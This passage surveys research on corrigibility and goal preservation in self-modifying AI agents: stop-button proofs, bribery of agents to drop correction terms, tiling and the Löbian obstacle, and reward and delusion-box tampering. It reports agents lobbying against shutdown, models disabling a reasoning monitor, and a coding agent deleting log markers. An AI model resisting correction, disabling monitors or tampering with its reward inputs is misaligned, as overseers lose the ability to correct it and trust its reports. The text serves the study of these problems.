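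Equivalence would not justify this step. If the agent accepted the change to 1.5, the next state would certainly contain a different function *s*. The action is worth 20 + 0.9 × 200 = 200, but all of that value is in terms with *s* ≠ *r*, so dropping them would leave 0. A proof based on equivalence would have to keep these terms and show that *V*(*R*, *sy*) equals *V*(*R*, *Ry*), meaning that the successor does as well as the original in every later situation it can reach, including after any further changes it makes to itself. C2 and C3 would also have to cover every function the agent might adopt. Even then, the successor might break a tie differently and so act differently from the original while scoring the same.

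With the reward function fixed, the rest of the proof is substitution, working backwards from the press.

1. From the second step after the press, *R* and *R_S* give identical scores. By C2 and C3, replacing one with the other throughout the calculation changes none of the numbers, so an agent with *R* and an agent with *R_S* choose the same action.
2. In the first step after the press, *R* also includes the correction. This depends on the situation but not on what the agent does next, so it adds the same amount to every option and the choice is again the same. The total value at this point is *V*(*R_S*, *R_S x*) + *f_c*, which equals *V*(*R_N*, *R_N x*).
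3. Before the press, *R* is the same as *R_N*. Every future that leads to a press is worth, from that point on, what an agent with *R_N* would have earned. The agent's calculation therefore matches that of an agent with *R_N*, and so does its choice.

The proof thus assumes that the agent's reward function *R* stays the same, and concludes that the agent acts like one with *R_N* before the button is pressed and like one with *R_S* afterwards. Those agents have different reward functions from *R*, so equal behaviour doesn't show that a reward function is unchanged. Pressing the button doesn't change the agent's goal, because *R* is a single function that responds to events, like the mixture of utility functions that Hibbard discusses.

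Holtman proves that the actions are exactly the same, not just equally good, in every possible world state. This is a stronger result than Everitt and colleagues' theorem, but it requires a stronger assumption, that the agent preserves its reward function in every one of those states.

### When the premise fails

Breaking ties in favour of preservation removes one threat to C1, but C1 could still fail if no action preserves the function or if changing it is strictly better.

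Holtman illustrates the first with the "Unstoppable Weasel", which enters the agent's computer and scrambles the reward function by chewing the wiring. Nothing the agent does can prevent this, so *dntu*(*x*) is empty and no agent can be corrigible in such a world.

A "Bribal Cat" illustrates the second. Just before step 3, it offers to create new petrol cars if the agent deletes the correction term from its reward function. The simulated agent refuses a bribe of 4 cars but accepts 6.

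The rules of the factory explain these figures. Without the correction term, the successor will lobby to delay the press, which is three steps away. Each step of lobbying uses up one step and pushes the press back by 0.6, so the press comes 0.4 steps closer. After seven steps of lobbying only 0.2 remain, and an eighth could not prevent a press at the end of that step, so the successor goes back to building ten cars. By the original function, the delay is worth nothing, and each step of lobbying wastes one petrol car, or 2 points. Discounted to step 3, the waste comes to

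$$2 \times (0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^7) \approx 9.4$$

A bribe of 4 cars is worth 8 points, which doesn't make up for the lost production, but a bribe of 6 cars is worth 12 and does. The agent gives up its corrigibility for the equivalent of five cars because its reward function counts only the lost production and puts no value on being correctable. When its lobbying is more powerful, it may start lobbying before the Cat arrives, to put its successor in a better position.

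Holtman makes the agent harder to bribe by subtracting 10,000 points for any change to the reward function. The bribe must now be worth about 10,009.4 points, or 5,004.7 cars, and in the simulation the agent refuses 5,004 cars and accepts 5,006. The penalty also makes the agent keep the reward function identical, not just equivalent, because even the harmless change to 1.5 now loses it 10,000 points.

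A large penalty may lead the agent to divert a lot of resources to protecting its reward function from very unlikely events, such as a giant meteorite impact. It also makes the agent easier to blackmail. For example, someone might threaten to delete the correction term unless the agent hands over 2 cars, worth 4 points. Without the penalty, the agent should comply only if it thinks the threat is more than about 43% likely to succeed (4 divided by 9.4), but with the penalty, a chance of 1 in 2,500 is enough.

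Holtman found that C3 can fail as well when he tried to complete the proof without it. Suppose the agent can build a machine that reads the agent's reward function and halts all electric car production if it finds *R_S*. The real agent has *R*, so the machine never halts production. But the correction term subtracts what an agent with *R_S* would earn, and the machine reduces that from 100 to 0. The correction rises to 200, and a press becomes worth 300 in total. The agent therefore builds the machine and lobbies for an earlier press.

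Shielding the agent's computer would make *R* and *R_S* hard to tell apart, but an agent with a flawed understanding of physics might still believe it could build a working detector. Holtman's better solution revises the correction term so that the imagined agents keep *R* in storage while pursuing *R_N* or *R_S*, leaving no difference for a detector to find. The revised proof needs neither C2 nor C3.

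It still needs a version of C1, which Holtman thinks is probably unavoidable. Without that assumption, exact equality of actions is too strong a requirement, and a weaker result would have to replace it. One could try to show, for example, that two agents act alike until one of them fails to protect its reward function, but Holtman leaves this open.

### Accepting any new goal

A stop button allows one correction, which the designers must write in advance. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) extends the method to any number of corrections. The agent has a permanent "container" reward function, which applies whatever "payload" reward function people last uploaded through an input terminal. A balancing term compensates the agent for each change of payload. As long as the terminal works, the agent takes the action that an agent with only the current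 payload would take. People can therefore change the goal completely while the container stays the same.

Hudson (2026) objects in *Corrigibility Transformation* that Holtman's design needs a world model that excludes the agent or the update signals. The objection is partly right about the follow-up paper, where the world state includes the signals but not the container function. It does not apply to the original car factory example, where the reward function is part of the world.

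Hudson's model also includes the agent's goal in the world state, but defines corrigibility by what the agent would choose. Let *P* be the real probabilities of what happens next, and let *P_C* be the same except that, in some chosen set of states, authorised updates leave the goal unchanged. A goal is corrigible if, for every state and every such set, the same actions are optimal under *P* as under *P_C*. With a corrigible goal, the prospect of an update never affects what the agent should do now.

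To construct such a goal, Hudson first gives the agent a free choice, with every action, to accept or refuse updates. An agent that can refuse at no cost has no reason to spend anything on preventing them. Hudson then replaces the original goal *G* with one that looks only one step ahead and scores each action by

$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot [\,i = 1\,]$$

The subscript *i* is 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it refuses. *Q_G*(*s*, *a*₀) is the action's predicted value under the original goal if the agent refuses updates, and δ is a small bonus for accepting them.

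In the car factory, building petrol cars and refusing all updates would be worth 200, and spending the first step on lobbying would be worth 198. With a bonus of 1, the four options score as follows.

| | Refuse updates | Accept updates |
|---|---|---|
| Build ten petrol cars | 200 | 201 |
| Build nine and lobby | 198 | 199 |

The agent builds cars and accepts the update. The size of the bonus doesn't affect which cars it builds, because every action that accepts the update gets the same bonus.

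Hudson proves that this goal is corrigible and does not reduce performance before the first update, provided that the original goal puts no value on which goal the agent has. The performance result also requires that the world respond only to the agent's actions. These conditions resemble C2 and C3. Nothing in the proof corresponds to C1. Each score is a prediction about refusing updates, so it stays the same whether or not an update later replaces the goal. Comparing whole sets of optimal actions also removes the need for a tie-breaking rule in the definition.

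Holtman's approach predicts the agent's actions exactly at every later step and gives the agent a reason to keep the part of its reward function that makes it stop. Hudson's result doesn't depend on the reward function being preserved, but the approach gives the agent less reason to preserve its corrigibility. *Q_G* treats an agent with the transformed goal as if it pursued the original one, so changing the transformed goal back to the original scores the same as no change, provided that making the change loses no reward. Hudson proves that the agent has no incentive to tamper with its goal, which doesn't mean it has an incentive to preserve that goal.

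Hudson also points out that the definition of a reward function is circular if it scores world states that themselves contain reward functions. A state also can't contain every such function, for the same reason that the actions in Everitt and colleagues' model can't contain every policy. One of Hudson's solutions is for the state to contain a physical representation of the function, such as its parameters. If Holtman's model did this, the condition *s* = *r* would require identical representations, which is closer to code identity than to function identity.

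The experiments so far provide more evidence about accepting updates than about preserving corrigibility. In a small simulated maze, where a shutdown signal came 90% of the time, agents trained on the transformed goal accepted shutdown in about 90% of runs, and agents trained in other ways did so in fewer than 10%. Hudson also told three language models that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat on a coding task. When the models had the option to disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time if their goal was to pass the tests without getting caught, and 1% of the time with the transformed goal. But the prompt for the transformed goal included an instruction to act as though they would disable the monitor "without actually disabling the monitor", so the drop may only show that they followed it.

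To handle successors, Hudson adds a penalty for creating any agent that isn't itself corrigible and makes it large enough to outweigh any possible gain. This avoids the indifference that Soares and colleagues found, but it assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents. Hudson acknowledges that fully defining those actions is beyond the scope of the paper.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) requires every new agent to inherit the same five core utility functions "verbatim", which avoids the need to recognise bad successors. This returns to unchanged code as the criterion, and it works only as long as nobody tampers with the copies. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever violate corrigibility, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem. Nayebi argues that an auditor can still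 check an agent's behaviour efficiently over a limited number of steps. But test runs can miss a rare violation if the agent or its environment behaves randomly, and even a perfect check cannot rule out violations after the last step it covers.

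## Proofs that an agent can trust its successors

Copying a goal word for word into a successor determines what the successor will aim for, but the parent agent also has to trust its judgement. Omohundro takes that trust for granted when he assumes that a successor with the same utility function will usually do best by that function. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff looked for a proof that an agent can trust its successors. A property "tiles" if an agent that has it has no motive to remove it from its later selves or successors, so that it repeats like a pattern across a floor. They found that an agent that acts only on logical proofs has trouble trusting even an exact copy of itself.

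### A shared goal and Löb's theorem

In their model, the goal is a formula *G*, and the agent reasons in a formal system *T*, a set of axioms and rules of inference strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The agent doesn't maximise a number. It takes an action *b* only if it can prove that taking *b* makes *G* true:

$$T \vdash b \rightarrow G$$

Suppose a heating controller has the goal "the pipes never freeze" and could hand over to a new controller that finds proofs much faster. The successor has the same formula, system and rule. The two goals have the same text and mathematical content, so someone who compared only the goals would find nothing wrong.

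To approve the handover, the old controller has to prove that the pipes will be safe under the new one. It knows that the new controller will take an action *b′* only if there is a proof in *T* that *b′* protects the pipes. But the existence of a proof is one statement and the safety of the pipes is another. To get from the first to the second, the old controller needs *T* to endorse its own proofs. If □φ stands for "*T* proves φ", it needs

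$$\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$$

where φ is the statement *b′* → *G*.

Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if *T* proves □φ → φ, then *T* also proves φ. The system therefore cannot prove that its proofs of a statement are reliable unless it already proves the statement. Löb's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself.

1. Choose a sentence ψ that is equivalent, provably in *T*, to □ψ → φ ("if *T* proves ψ, then φ"). Gödel's methods always supply one.
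2. If *T* proves ψ, it also proves □ψ → φ. It proves □ψ too, because it can check its own proofs, so it proves φ. *T* can carry out this reasoning itself, and therefore proves □ψ → □φ.
3. Suppose *T* also proves □φ → φ. Then it proves □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ, so it proves ψ.
4. Since *T* proves ψ, it proves □ψ, and by step 3 it proves φ.

If *T* endorsed all its own proofs, φ could be "0 = 1", and *T* would prove that as well.

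The old controller can therefore vouch for the new one's action only if it can already prove for itself that the action protects the pipes. That defeats the purpose of building a controller that is better at finding proofs. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this inability to form trust the "Löbian obstacle".

A controller that reasons in a stronger system can still approve a successor that reasons in a weaker one. Let *T*₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus axioms stating that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, let *T*₂ do the same for *T*₁, and so on. A controller that reasons in *T*₃ can approve a successor that uses *T*₂, which can approve one that uses *T*₁, which can approve one that uses *T*₀, where the chain stops. Starting from *T*₁₀₀ allows a hundred successors, and *G* stays the same throughout, but each successor can prove less than its parent, which is the opposite of self-improvement.

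Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss several ways round the obstacle. One of them, parametric polymorphism, hides the countdown in a variable. The system *T*_κ has a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, and for every statement φ about κ it has the axiom

$$\big(\kappa > 0 \,\wedge\, \Box\varphi(\kappa)\big) \rightarrow \varphi(\kappa - 1)$$

where □ now means "*T*_κ proves". Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the system vouches for φ(κ − 1) and not for φ(κ), which is what it proved.

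Suppose each controller acts only on a proof that the pipes won't freeze in the next κ hours, and the handover takes an hour. The old controller can infer that whatever the new one does will protect the pipes for κ − 1 hours after it takes over. If the pipes are also safe during the handover, they are protected for the full κ hours that the old controller's rule requires. Every generation can use the same system, so the chain can continue indefinitely.

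The drawback is that no controller in the chain proves that the pipes will never freeze. Each proves only that they are safe for κ hours, and none can prove that κ is at least 1. An outsider can see that the proof works for every value of κ and conclude that the pipes are safe forever, but the controllers can't reach that conclusion inside *T*_κ. The designers have had to replace their original goal with a weaker one so that each controller can trust the next.

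### Successors that nobody can predict

A parent that could work out all its successor's actions would not need to trust the successor's proofs, but it would have to be at least as clever as the successor. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with the "Vingean Principle", that a proof of trust has to allow for a parent that cannot predict what its successor will do. The parent must rely on more abstract facts about how the successor chooses, much as a weak chess player can predict that a grandmaster will win without being able to predict the grandmaster's next move. The principle is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who wrote about how hard it is to portray minds greater than one's own. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on this sort of reasoning, which they call Vingean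 reflection.

The principle is a problem for any definition of goal preservation that requires checking behaviour in advance, because the parent can't list a cleverer successor's actions and compare them with its own. It can sometimes prove that two programs behave identically without running either, for instance when one is a line-by-line translation of the other, but a translated copy is no cleverer than the original. A cleverer successor is worth building because it will sometimes act differently. A new heating controller that starts the heater earlier, and so keeps the room closer to 20 degrees, fails a test of identical behaviour but does better by the original utility function. For self-improvement, then, the parent should try to show that the successor is optimal under the original utility function, and it has to do so from what it knows about the successor's goal and how the successor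 makes decisions.

Everitt and colleagues' theorem addresses the right question, but their realistic agent forecasts what every successor would do after every history, so the proof does not respect the principle. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski (2024) objects similarly to results based on reflective oracles, a mathematical device that lets agents assign probabilities to their own decisions and those of agents like themselves. The device lets a computation look ahead to the output of any computation, including its own. No feasible computer can do this, and a parent that can foresee everything can easily trust its successor.

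### From proofs to expected utility

In the comments on *Seeking Collaborators*, a reader asked whether the Löbian obstacle was worth so much effort, since designers might keep one level of the learning algorithm fixed and let everything else improve. Demski replied that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach. He thought results about probabilities could be strong enough, with much less suspicious-looking solutions, and that maximising expected value better described how agents act. He also preferred proving safety properties of a whole system, and showing that they tile, to having an agent prove a safety condition for every action.

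Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. According to Demski and colleagues, he did not prove that any probabilistic agent tiles.

Demski still expects Löb-like reasoning to matter for cooperation between agents, but hopes to base it on Payor's lemma. By this lemma, if *T* proves □(□φ → φ) → φ, then *T* proves φ. The proof needs no self-referential sentence. Since φ implies □φ → φ, a proof of φ yields a proof of □φ → φ, and the premise then yields φ. So *T* proves □φ → φ. It therefore proves □(□φ → φ), and the premise gives φ. *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) considers a program that accepts successors it can prove safe. The program at first fails to prove itself safe, but regains self-trust after a small change.

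*Understanding Trust* defines trust without the logical setting. One agent trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. The two can be the same agent at different times, and the definition is always relative to a set of possible modifications.

Many agents fail this test. In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor, Omega, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. An ordinary agent that has seen heads refuses, because paying is now a loss. But before the toss, paying has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, while refusing has an expected value of $0. An agent that expects to refuse therefore has a reason to rewrite itself before the toss.

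Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) removes this reason. Its agents take the action they would have wanted to commit to before they learned which situation they were in, so they pay on heads without any rewriting. The later version, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy at once:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[u \mid \pi^* = \pi\right]$$

Inside the expectation, π\* is the agent's name for its own policy, whatever that turns out to be. The original version, UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time. When it observes *o*, it takes

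$$\pi^*(o) = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\left[u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\right]$$

but calculates the expectation with its prior beliefs, which do not take *o* into account. The agent's memory counts as part of the observation.

### Effective policies and fairness

*Understanding Trust* models a self-modification as an action that forces the agent to take certain actions when it receives certain other observations. In this model, every self-modification has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. If a robot can rewire itself with a soldering iron, the counterpart is pretending to use the iron.

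To find the effective policy of π, written eff(π), one replaces a self-modification with its twin, writes the forced actions into the policy, and repeats until no self-modifications remain. A controller that rewires itself at noon to heat at full power at midnight has the same effective policy as one that pretends to rewire itself and chooses full power at midnight anyway. Demski and colleagues assume that the process always ends in a single policy, which rules out endless loops of self-modification. In this model, every self-modification is certain to work.

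Their main assumption is Policy Fairness:

$$\text{eff}(\pi_1) = \text{eff}(\pi_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[u \mid \pi^* = \pi_1] = \mathbb{E}[u \mid \pi^* = \pi_2]$$

Theorem 1 then follows. For any self-modifying policy π, the effective policy eff(π) contains no self-modifications, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π). By Policy Fairness, π and eff(π) have the same expected utility. Every self-modifying policy therefore ties with one that does not self-modify, so a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to self-modify.

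Policy Fairness makes behavioural equivalence a premise of the theorem. It requires that an agent's utility depend only on what the agent would do on each observation, so its program text, its internal scores and the meaning of its internal terms matter only if they change its actions. The theorem therefore cannot be evidence that behaviour is the right thing to preserve. The assumption could have been stronger, since it equates two policies only if their effective policies agree on every observation, including those that never occur.

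"No strict preference" is also a modest conclusion. If eff(π) is optimal, so is π, and the agent may choose either. Like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, it could change itself completely as long as it expected no loss as measured by its original utility function. The model doesn't include the successor's utility function. It treats a self-modification only as a list of forced actions and uses the original *u* to evaluate the results.

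Demski and colleagues explain fairness with the example of a world that punishes agents for being written in C++ rather than Python. In the reverse case, a world pays 100 to any agent written in C++. A controller written in Python earns 50 for its work and can translate itself into C++ without changing any of its other actions. Its effective policy is to pretend to translate itself and carry on working. Policy Fairness requires the two policies to have equal value, but translating is worth 150 and pretending is worth 50. The controller strictly prefers to rewrite itself, and the theorem does not apply.

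In that world the rewrite is harmless by most standards. The code has changed, but the controller still heats the room exactly as before. Policy Fairness excludes the Simpleton Gambit for the same reason, although an agent that accepts the gambit stops pursuing its goal.

Demski and colleagues find Theorem 1 unsatisfying for another reason. A UDT 1.1 agent makes all its decisions in one enormous calculation, so it has no later decisions to trust. A realistic agent has to do some new thinking in each situation.

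### Trusting one choice at a time

An agent using UDT 1.0 makes a new decision after each observation, but it can fail to coordinate those decisions. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first press before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. The agent knows which press it is making, so the two presses are responses to different observations. If it is 90% sure that its other press will be red, the expected value of pressing red is 0.9 × $5 = $4.50, and the expected value of pressing green is 0.1 × $10 = $1. It therefore presses red, and if it reasons this way both times, it earns $5 instead of $10.

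Such an agent has a good reason to modify itself, because if it could press green and also make itself press green the second time, it would expect $10.

Theorem 2 excludes these cases by assuming Policy Coordination, which requires that if another policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its actions, taken singly, must look at least as good as the action the agent actually takes. Suppose that on some observation the agent strictly prefers a self-modification. By Policy Fairness, its effective policy is just as good as its actual one. By Policy Coordination, the effective policy's action on that observation must then look at least as good as the self-modification. This contradicts the strict preference, because that action is not a self-modification. Demski and colleagues call Policy Coordination "bold and unjustifiable", since the agent trusts itself only because the theorem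 assumes that it judges its own choices to be good.

Theorem 3 replaces it with assumptions about how the agent reasons. Suppose that at noon a controller can leave itself alone or rewire itself to heat at full or half power at midnight. Full power is worth 8 and half power is worth 6. Rewiring, or pretending to, subtracts 0.1 from that value.

1. Limited Self-Modification requires each self-modification to force exactly one action on one other observation, and the forced action can't itself be a self-modification. Under Fine-Grained Fairness, rewiring for half power is worth the same as pretending to rewire and choosing half power anyway, which is 5.9. Rewiring for full power is worth 7.9.
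2. The best combination of a noon action that isn't a self-modification and a midnight action must be worth at least as much. Here it is to leave the wiring alone and heat at full power, for 8.
3. Under Faith in Joint Argmax, the controller expects at least 8 from leaving itself alone and then taking whichever midnight action belongs to the best combination, even if it hasn't worked out which action that is.
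4. Under Action Coordination, the controller is certain that this is also the midnight action that looks best by itself.
5. Under Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the controller is certain that it will take the action that looks best by itself, because that is how UDT 1.0 chooses. Leaving itself alone is therefore worth at least 8, and it does not strictly prefer either kind of rewiring.

At noon, the controller needs to know only how it will decide at midnight, without knowing what it will do. This is the kind of trust that the Vingean principle requires.

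But Faith in Joint Argmax is a very strong assumption. Suppose the controller thinks there is a 20% chance that its midnight calculation will favour half power. It expects 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6 from leaving itself alone, so it prefers to rewire itself for full power, which is worth 7.9. To avoid this, it must already value its future choice as highly as if it knew the answer. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and concede that the assumption nearly violates the Vingean principle.

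They also point out that the proof puts expectations inside other expectations, so the agent has to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Paul Christiano and others have proposed a consistent framework for such self-reference, but no computer could run it. The theorem covers only a narrow range of self-modifications, in which an agent overrides one of its later decisions rather than building a cleverer successor. Demski and colleagues expect that others can relax this limit, though probably not completely for agents that learn, since an agent can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself.

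In a follow-up by Demski, *Communication & Trust* (2025), the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation, so self-modifications are no longer a separate class with guaranteed effects. Demski calls this an incremental improvement in *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026). In his notes on the paper, Demski (2025) traces it to Scott Garrabrant's suggestion that instances of a UDT agent might communicate, and says his own first proof sketch was incorrect. He still sees fundamental unknowns in how one agent can trust another, according to his profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

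### Agents that have not finished thinking

The controller that is unsure of its midnight calculation lacks logical omniscience, the ability to know at once everything that follows from what it knows. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) point out in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that the dominant theories of rational choice assume this ability. Garrabrant and colleagues offered an alternative in 2016 with logical induction, which gives probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or refuted. The probabilities behave like market prices and improve with time, so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk.

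Sam Eisenstat proved a limited tiling result for agents of this type. The agent chooses 0 or 1 each turn, and its utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of choices. Later choices matter less, so the proof rescales utility each turn to keep the differences in utility from shrinking to zero. For any fixed number of turns *c*, the agent eventually expects its own next *c* choices to yield at least as much utility as those of any rival algorithm that is quick to compute. This holds for a single turn because the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The proof then extends the comparison one turn at a time, using the agent's current expectations of what it will expect later.

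The result needs an assumption similar to Faith in Joint Argmax. In the long run, the agent must expect the same utility from "whatever I choose" as from the specific action it does choose, even if something else had made its last *c* choices. A hostile environment can violate this assumption by simulating the agent and penalising the action it predicts. The agent then expects a utility of ½ from either specific action, because it can't tell which one the environment will penalise, but 0 from "whatever I choose".

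Other obstacles are harder to attribute to a hostile world. The proof requires the agent to work out the rival's actions in advance, so it fails if the rival observes its surroundings or uses the agent's future beliefs. This excludes any successor as capable as the agent. The agent also gets no feedback on actions it never takes, and rewriting its source code is likely to be one of them. The result is hard to extend to an ever longer future, because each added turn requires more of the agent's approximations to be accurate at once.

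One obstacle is that the utility function has to identify the agent's own actions among all the mathematical objects that a logical inductor considers. Suppose it describes them as "the output of program P", and the agent then replaces P with a better program Q. The utility function's code is unchanged, but it no longer refers to the agent's actions, because it scores what P would have done while Q controls what happens. One remedy is to define the *n*th action as the choice of the *n*th agent in the sequence of self-modifications, which always refers to whichever program is acting.

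UDT adds another difficulty, because its agents act on their prior beliefs, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues want such an agent to use later information whenever doing so helps. In their example, Omega's coin has an unknown bias, and the agent first watches some practice tosses. If Omega bases its reward on what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. Nobody has yet worked out how to get this behaviour when the new information comes from thinking rather than observation.

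### An attempt to drop omniscience

Ed (2026), in *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to remove omniscience from Theorem 3. Ed, who gives no surname, is a mathematics PhD student at a National Academy of Sciences and published the work on a personal website. The work has no standing in the field, so its value depends on its individual steps.

The first step is sound and easy to check. If Faith in Joint Argmax fails by at most ε, the agent undervalues its future choice by at most ε. The proof uses this assumption only once and no other step multiplies the error, so the agent prefers a self-modification by at most ε. The doubtful controller undervalued its midnight choice by 0.4 and preferred rewiring by 0.3, which is within this limit. Errors in Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure also simply add to the limit. This is much better than the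 exponential losses that Tětek and colleagues found for imperfect optimisers, but those losses came from long chains of successors, while Ed's limit applies to a single forced action.

Ed then lets the agent face the same decision repeatedly and learn from the results, using the bounded agents of Oesterheld and colleagues. Each hypothesis these agents test pairs a recommended action with a promised reward. Ed concludes that the agent's preference for self-modification, averaged over all rounds so far, tends to zero.

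The average error can approach zero even if the errors never stop. If the controller undervalued itself by 0.4 on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the average error after a million rounds would be only 0.0004, yet on infinitely many rounds it would still prefer to rewire itself. Such rare errors would hardly matter for most decisions, but one is enough to cause a permanent self-modification.

Ed gives two versions of the result, with different assumptions. One version assumes branch independence, meaning that what the agent does on one observation carries no information about what it does on another. It also assumes that a single noon action is best whatever happens at midnight, and that the truly best noon action is not a self-modification. The last assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion, since Ed then only has to show that the agent's estimates approach the true values. The other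 version replaces the first two assumptions with a weaker one, but then the agent may miss the best policy overall.

The other version needs none of these conditions. Instead, the agent commits to trying every combination of actions infinitely often, but less and less frequently. It can learn what rewiring itself is worth without doing it, by pretending to rewire and then taking the action that rewiring would have forced. Fine-Grained Fairness guarantees that pretending and actually rewiring are worth the same. In the world that rewards C++, though, a controller that only pretended to translate itself would learn nothing about the reward.

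Diffractor (2018) noted that exploration steps break the argument in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, which requires an agent that always takes the action it rates highest. Ed avoids this problem by making exploration so rare that it contributes nothing to the long-run average. This method requires a world that repeats the same problem forever with constant average payoffs, so an agent that decides only once cannot use it.

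In both versions, the modified agent keeps the same logical inductor and so the same beliefs. If a successor had its own inductor, there would be two sets of probabilities, and Ed leaves open how the parent should then value the successor's choices.

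## What a utility function refers to, and when that stays the same

A utility function can lose its referent, the thing in the world it is about, even if the function itself is unchanged, as in the case of the agent that replaced program P with Q. How this can happen depends on what the function takes as input.

A utility function over percepts scores what the agent observes, such as a thermometer reading. A utility function over model states scores the world as the agent's model represents it, such as the model's estimate of the air temperature in a room. Designers usually want a function over things in the world, such as the air itself, but a program can only take representations as input. The function is about the air only if its input represents the air.

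### Functions over percepts

If a utility function scores only percepts, it stays well defined whatever the agent learns. The heating controller could revise its physics and still score thermometer readings as before. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, points out that the set of possible percept sequences is one part of an agent's ontology that does not change. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent for learning in any computable environment, relies on this by maximising a reward that arrives with its percepts. De Blanc still finds the approach unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the environment. A reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

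The controller could put the thermometer in a small insulated box and keep the box at exactly 20 degrees. Every reading would then get the best possible score, even if the room were freezing.

Ring and Orseau study this kind of manipulation with an imaginary device, the delusion box, which sits between the agent and the rest of the environment. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a program *d*. The box applies *d* to the true observation *oᵉ*, and the agent receives only the result:

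$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

An agent that maximises reward will program the box to show a reward of 1, the maximum. Suppose it gives probability *P* to the existence of such a box, and would get an average reward of *r̄* without using it. Using the box is worth at least *P* per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most *Pr̄* + (1 − *P*), even if a world without a box would pay the full reward. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

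$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}$$

For an average reward of 0.6, that is a probability of about 71%.

An agent with a single goal whose value halves with every step of delay may need much less evidence that the box exists. If it can reach the goal in 13 steps without the box, and the box can display the required observations in 3, it uses the box once it thinks the chance that the box exists is above 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. An agent that wants to predict its percepts correctly sets the box to a sequence that is easy to predict. Ring and Orseau found only one type of agent that would not use the box constantly, which is an agent that seeks knowledge, because it learns nothing about the world from a signal it wrote itself.

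They add that building the agent as a Gödel machine would not prevent any of this, because faked percepts do score higher under a utility function defined over percepts. The code and the function stay the same throughout, and even the referent is unchanged, because the function was only ever about percepts.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. An agent tampers with the function if it changes the program that computes the reward or corrupts the feedback that trains the program. It tampers with the inputs if it leaves the program alone and changes the information the program receives.

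They illustrate both with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its designers want diamonds, but not rocks, in a goal area. In one version, two numbers stored in the grid set the reward for each diamond and each rock, and the agent can flip their signs by standing on them. An ordinary reward-maximiser makes both numbers positive and collects everything. In the other version, the reward function counts the diamonds that the agent sees in the goal area, and the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. The reward-maximiser covers its whole view with these pictures and then walks to the goal area.

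An agent that judges the future by its present reward function, as Everitt's realistic agents do, has no reason to flip the numbers just to collect more reward. But it still has reason to use the pictures, because they score well by the present function. In a documented case of input tampering from 2025, the coding agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment deleted the markers from its log.

Input tampering is harder to define than function tampering. Anyone can copy a reward function and test it on any input, but the relation between the world and a camera image changes whenever the agent turns its head. Everitt and colleagues therefore count a change as tampering only if it takes this relation outside the range the designers intended. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver, use it to appear to be at its destination, and stop driving.

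In principle, a reward function can avoid the problem while still scoring only actions and percepts. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, a function of the whole history can reward the agent only as long as it has followed that policy. In the grid, the policy is to move one step up, move one step right, and then stop. But this is the same function as the one that rewards following π, and a designer who knew the right policy could program it directly.

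### Functions over the agent's model

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard responded to the delusion box by defining utility in terms of the agent's model of the environment. The agent infers a model from its history, then calculates utility from the states in that model. Its percepts are evidence about those states and have no value of their own. If a controller of this type boxed in its thermometer, its model would attribute the reading of 20 to the box. The model would still put the room at, say, 10 degrees, so the score would be −10.

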